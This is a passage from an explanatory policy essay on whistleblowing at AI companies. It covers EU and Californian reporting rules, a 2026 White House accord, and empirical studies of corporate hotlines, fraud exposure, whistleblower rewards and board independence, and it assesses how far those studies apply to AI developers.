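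The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore respond to a report by investigating the model itself, while the Labor Department in Washington would mainly investigate how the employer treated the worker.

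This is less help to the many researchers who work in California. They can send a report to the AI Office, but a European directive would not stop an American employer from dismissing them. SB 53 would not clearly help either, because foreign regulators are not among the recipients it covers. A researcher who warned Brussels would be safer if they also told California's attorney general, though the company could still say it dismissed them over the European report.

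The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find, and not retaliating against people who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code suggests publishing the policy as one way to make it easy to find, but Google, Mistral and xAI had not published theirs by June 2026. Because the code treats these practices as signs of a good culture, not as separate obligations, an employee would have little basis to sue a company for neglecting them.

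### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by the end of the year.

Neither step gives employees a new right. An engineer punished for speaking frankly to an auditor could not sue under a voluntary accord, and SB 53 does not list auditors among the recipients of protected disclosures. The engineer would be safer reporting the same facts to a manager or the attorney general, which makes little sense if the auditor is best able to check them.

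The accord could still help employees indirectly. People who join the new safety teams in California will probably be responsible for assessing critical risks, which would make them covered employees under SB 53. The larger a company's team, the more of its staff would have legal protection. Auditors may also find problems that employees were afraid to report, particularly if they can interview staff without managers present.

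The minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could require companies to let staff contact the auditors in confidence and forbid retaliation against those who do. Even then, employees could enforce these protections only if a statute allowed it or the companies wrote them into their employment contracts.

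## What studies of other companies show about hotlines and boards

AI companies publish almost nothing about how often staff use their reporting channels or what happens afterwards. Companies in other industries have had hotlines and independent directors for decades, and foundations have owned some European companies for even longer. Economists have studied all three, but mostly in relation to profits, accounting fraud and ordinary workplace misconduct, so some results apply to AI developers much better than others.

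### Testing hotlines by using them

In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines at a random sample of 250 large American listed companies. Soltes sent nearly all of them four questions about possible misconduct. One was about a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school and might later vote on the company's zoning. The others were about harassment, discrimination, and a department that was holding back invoices.

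A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone number, a bounced email or a link to the wrong page. One hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then realized her mistake and used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

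Companies did much better once a question got through. About 90% replied in time, according to *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), the published version of the study. But a prompt reply could still be poor. When asked about the parking lot, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymous reporting in their codes of conduct. This was more common at companies with several recent violations. They may have wanted to hide problems, or to get names so they could investigate faster.

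Soltes asked for advice about hypothetical conduct and did not answer follow-up questions, so his results don't show whether companies investigate reports well or retaliate against the people who make them. He cites the security company ADT, whose hotline would have passed most of his test. A manager there wrote that the hotline received over 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft, which cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

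This study would be the easiest to repeat at an AI company. An auditor could ask OpenAI's hotline what to do about a missing biological-weapons test, then see whether the company treats the question as one about misconduct or about safety. The auditor should get the company's consent first, because Harvard's lawyers worried that even hypothetical questions might create legal liability.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

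A high number of internal reports need not be a bad sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. An earlier summary of their work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives the size of the differences at just over 900 companies:

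| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. The difference in lawsuits is small. If an average company faced 100 suits over three years, the company with heavier hotline use would face about 93.

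Stubben and Welch think that managers who hear of problems early can fix them before anyone sues. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because good managers might both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. There is some reason to suspect this, since companies that used their hotlines more were more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less.

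The study's data came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. NAVEX sells hotline systems, including the one Anthropic uses, so the data can't be used to compare companies with and without hotlines.

Stubben and Welch also found no sign that heavier use of internal reporting channels led to more reports to regulators. This is some reassurance for executives who worry that a hotline will lead staff to complain to the government.

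The study gives an AI company good reason not to be alarmed if reports rise from none to 20 in a year. It is much weaker evidence that a hotline would prevent a dangerous release, because the reports concerned matters such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and accounting, which companies have long handled. A manager who receives a complaint about stolen laptops knows what to look for, but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

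### Who uncovers fraud

Hotline studies miss the problems that companies fail to catch. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees accounted for 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, the SEC for 7% and shareholders for 3%.

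Employees did comparatively well because they come across evidence at work, while outsiders have to look for it. This advantage should be at least as great at AI developers, where much of the important evidence is in unpublished test results. But in these cases employees exposed only about one fraud in six, so a company or government that relied on staff alone would have missed most of them.

Dyck and colleagues also looked at what happened to employees in 27 cases. In 37% of them, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the roughly 17 employees whose names became known, about 14 (82%) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. That rate is alarming, but the sample is small.

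It also describes the wrong group for estimating how dangerous it is for an employee to make an ordinary report. All 17 employees had exposed an alleged fraud at a large company that led to a shareholder lawsuit, usually with a settlement of at least $3 million. An employee who told a manager about false accounts and saw them corrected would not be in the sample. In some cases the order of events is also unclear. Nearly three in ten of the named employees brought wrongful-dismissal claims, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for reporting internally or whether they had gone public because they were fired.

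In the study, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to 24% afterward, when new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. Much else changed in those years, including the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, so the new standards may not explain the whole increase. The result is still encouraging for the White House accord, under which six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

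Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and there was no significant evidence that they gained other clients. If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may have a similar reason to keep quiet.

### The 75% and the 95%

AIWI bases its case for publishing reporting policies partly on two figures: about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, as did 95% of those who suffered retaliation. Together, the figures make internal reporting look very dangerous.

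Suppose that 100 people report wrongdoing, 75 of them to their employer first, and that employers punish 20 of the 100. If 95% of those punished had reported internally, that would be 19 people. The risk would be 19 in 75 for internal reporters, or about 25%, and 1 in 25 for everyone else, or 4%. Internal reporters would face about 6.3 times the risk:

(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The number of people punished cancels out, so it doesn't affect the answer. But the calculation doesn't work because the two percentages describe different populations.

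The 75% figure comes from the annual report of the SEC (2021), which paid awards to 108 people that year. About 60% of them (roughly 65) were current or former insiders of the companies they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew" about them, so some of the people counted in the 75% may never have made an internal report.

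Everyone in this group had also gone to the SEC and won an award, which most whistleblowers never do. The SEC may pay larger awards to people who report internally first, so this group had a financial reason to do so. 2021 may also not have been typical. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) noted that the share of award-winning insiders who skipped internal reporting had risen.

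The 95% figure comes from court decisions, although AIWI again attributes it to the SEC. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, reviews retaliation cases from 2010 to 2018 under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. Courts found illegal retaliation on the merits in 19 of them. Eighteen of those (95%) involved people who had reported only internally, and the other involved someone who had reported both internally and to the government.

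So none of the 19 had reported only to the government. The 5% in the formula is one person, who had also reported internally. If the calculation compared people who had reported internally with people who had not, the second group would contain no retaliation cases, and the formula would divide by zero.

Kohn and colleagues also examined a larger set of 102 cases, whether or not the employee had won. In 91% the employee had reported only internally, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. The "over 90%" figure that AIWI quotes elsewhere comes from this set. The mismatch with the SEC's figure is even clearer here, because most of these employees had never gone to the government, as all the SEC's award winners had. Only the four or so who did both resemble the award winners who had also reported internally.

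To compare the risks, one would need to know what share of all reporters use internal channels, including those who never win an award or go to court. The result depends enormously on that share. If 95% of retaliation cases involve internal reporters, then:

| Share of all reporters who report internally | Their risk compared with other reporters |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
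| 95% | The same |
| 99% | About a fifth as high |

The true share could well be near the bottom of the table, since Stubben and Welch found nearly two million internal reports at about 1,000 companies. But most of those reports had nothing to do with securities fraud, so they can't be used to establish the share. The evidence so far doesn't show whether reporting internally is more or less dangerous than going to the government.

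Going to the SEC may be safer for people who do it anonymously, but a good internal hotline can offer anonymity too.

Kohn and colleagues, most of whom work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, want Congress to restore Dodd-Frank's protection for people who report internally. Their data support this proposal better than they support any claim about whether internal or external reporting is riskier. If nearly everyone who goes to court over retaliation reported internally, a law that excludes internal reporters leaves out most of the people who need it, whichever route is riskier.

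A proper comparison would start with everyone who raised a concern at a group of companies, including people whose managers thanked them. Researchers would record how each person reported, how serious the concern was, whether the employer knew who had raised it, and what happened to the person's job and pay over the next couple of years. They would also need to follow similar colleagues who reported nothing, because some of the people who raised concerns would have lost their jobs anyway. AI companies could give an outside reviewer most of this information in confidence.

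### Paying whistleblowers and protecting them

The best evidence on whistleblower laws concerns rewards. Under Dodd-Frank, a person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money. Berger and Lee explain that the program's effect is hard to measure because it began for almost all listed American companies at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

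Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that first faced the threat of paid whistleblowers in 2011 with companies that had faced a similar threat for years. The latter had investments from the pension funds of states that already paid people for exposing fraud at companies in their funds' portfolios. If rewards deter fraud, the newly exposed companies should have changed more. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, they did, and their scores on a measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22%.

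In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated the effect of these state laws by using differences in when states adopted them between 1987 and 2010. Exposure to one of the laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

These studies come closer to showing cause than the hotline research does, because good management alone would not explain why companies changed when a new law began to apply to them. Their weakness is that nobody can observe fraud that stays hidden, so the 22% refers to a risk score rather than a count of actual frauds.

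Dyck and colleagues found further evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud in health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. They also checked whether larger rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits and found that health care had proportionately fewer. They found no evidence that the protection Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees changed how many frauds employees exposed. Their sample ended in 2004, only two years after the act passed, so a slower effect would not have shown up.

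There is better evidence that rewarding whistleblowers changes what companies do than that protecting them does. But California's SB 53 protects some workers without offering them rewards, and the bill before Congress takes the same approach. Protection may still be worth having for reasons of fairness.

Rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety, though, because they come out of penalties, and a company pays no penalty for releasing a dangerous but legal model. Even if a company breaks SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo had much more at stake, about $2 million in OpenAI equity, when he refused to sign his exit agreement. SEC awards also vary greatly from year to year. They totaled over $255 million for 47 people in fiscal year 2024 and just over $60 million for 48 people the year after, according to Phillips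 & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*.

### Independent directors

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The evidence that board independence improves a company's performance is weak. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, followed large American companies over several years and found that those with poor profits tended to add independent directors, but found no evidence that this improved their results.

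Struggling companies appoint more independent directors, so data from a single point in time could make those directors look harmful. It therefore matters whether the directors were appointed before or after a company's problems began.

The evidence for independent boards is more favorable in research on misconduct than in research on profits. Beasley (1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not, and found that the fraudulent companies had a smaller share of outside directors. Outside directors may have prevented fraud, or executives who intended to cheat may have avoided appointing them, and the comparison does not show which. The study is still more relevant to AI companies than the research on profits, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance arrangements are meant to restrain the company when profit and safety conflict.

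The hotline studies give mixed evidence on governance. Stubben and Welch found fewer hotline reports at companies with more rules that make it hard for shareholders to replace directors or sell the company, which they count as weak governance. But Soltes found no significant link between similar features, including shares with unequal votes, and whether a company discouraged anonymous reports. Anthropic's founders hold such shares, but these results give little basis for predicting how well its hotline will work.

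### Foundations as owners

Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other companies.

This suggests that a company can do well for decades without profit-seeking owners in control, which counts against the view that OpenAI's structure was bound to fail. But founders often gave the foundation a business that was already successful, so some of these companies would probably have lasted under any owner. The low turnover of managers could reflect the foundations' patience or their reluctance to confront managers. The Danish evidence doesn't show that foundations are good at such confrontation, which OpenAI's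 directors had trouble with in 2023.

A study of the foundations' own boards is more directly useful. Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's. Companies with more distance performed better financially.

At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap helps both the mission and commercial success. The Danish result is a correlation from much older and steadier businesses, but it gives some reason to doubt the claim about commercial success. It provides little evidence about the mission, because Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not whether the foundations achieved their charitable purposes.

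Research on public benefit corporations is less informative. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that venture capital firms were willing to invest in them, which counters the worry that the form would scare investors away. Investors may also have expected the form to cost them little, which would be consistent with how weakly it binds directors. To learn whether the form changes conduct, researchers would have to compare similar companies facing the same costly choice. Such choices are hard to observe because most public benefit corporations are small, young and private.

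### Young companies, valuable shares and harms that have not happened

Soltes's results should apply to AI developers with little adjustment, because a broken link prevents an AI researcher from reporting a concern just as it does an accountant. The failure rate could be higher among AI developers, since the companies he studied were large, established and more experienced at running compliance departments than most AI developers are.

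The link between reports and lawsuits applies less well to young companies. Stubben and Welch found that older companies used their hotlines more. Staff at a young company may be used to raising problems directly with a founder, which makes a low number of hotline reports even harder to interpret.

Large equity holdings also give AI workers a financial reason to stay quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that a company's share price fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation of a fraud. An AI engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 on paper if a warning had the same effect. Coworkers would lose money too, and might blame the engineer. At most of the companies in the study, ordinary employees had far less wealth tied to the share price. AI workers may therefore be slower to go public than the fraud studies suggest, although a worker who fears a catastrophe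 may care less about money than one who has found false invoices.

The harms people most fear from AI have not happened, and this is the hardest difference to allow for when applying studies of other companies. Studies of fraud begin with cases that came to light, and use fines, lawsuits and settlements to measure how serious they were. An engineer at an AI company might warn that a model could help someone make a pathogen. If the company adds safeguards and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the warning prevented one. If it ignores the warning and no attack follows, the engineer may look foolish even though the risk was real.

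In the meantime, researchers could study narrower questions of fact, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised and whether it told investors the truth about the result. These look much more like the questions raised by accounting fraud. Researchers could count how often staff reported a skipped test, how often the company then ran it before release, and how often the person who reported it was still employed there a year later.
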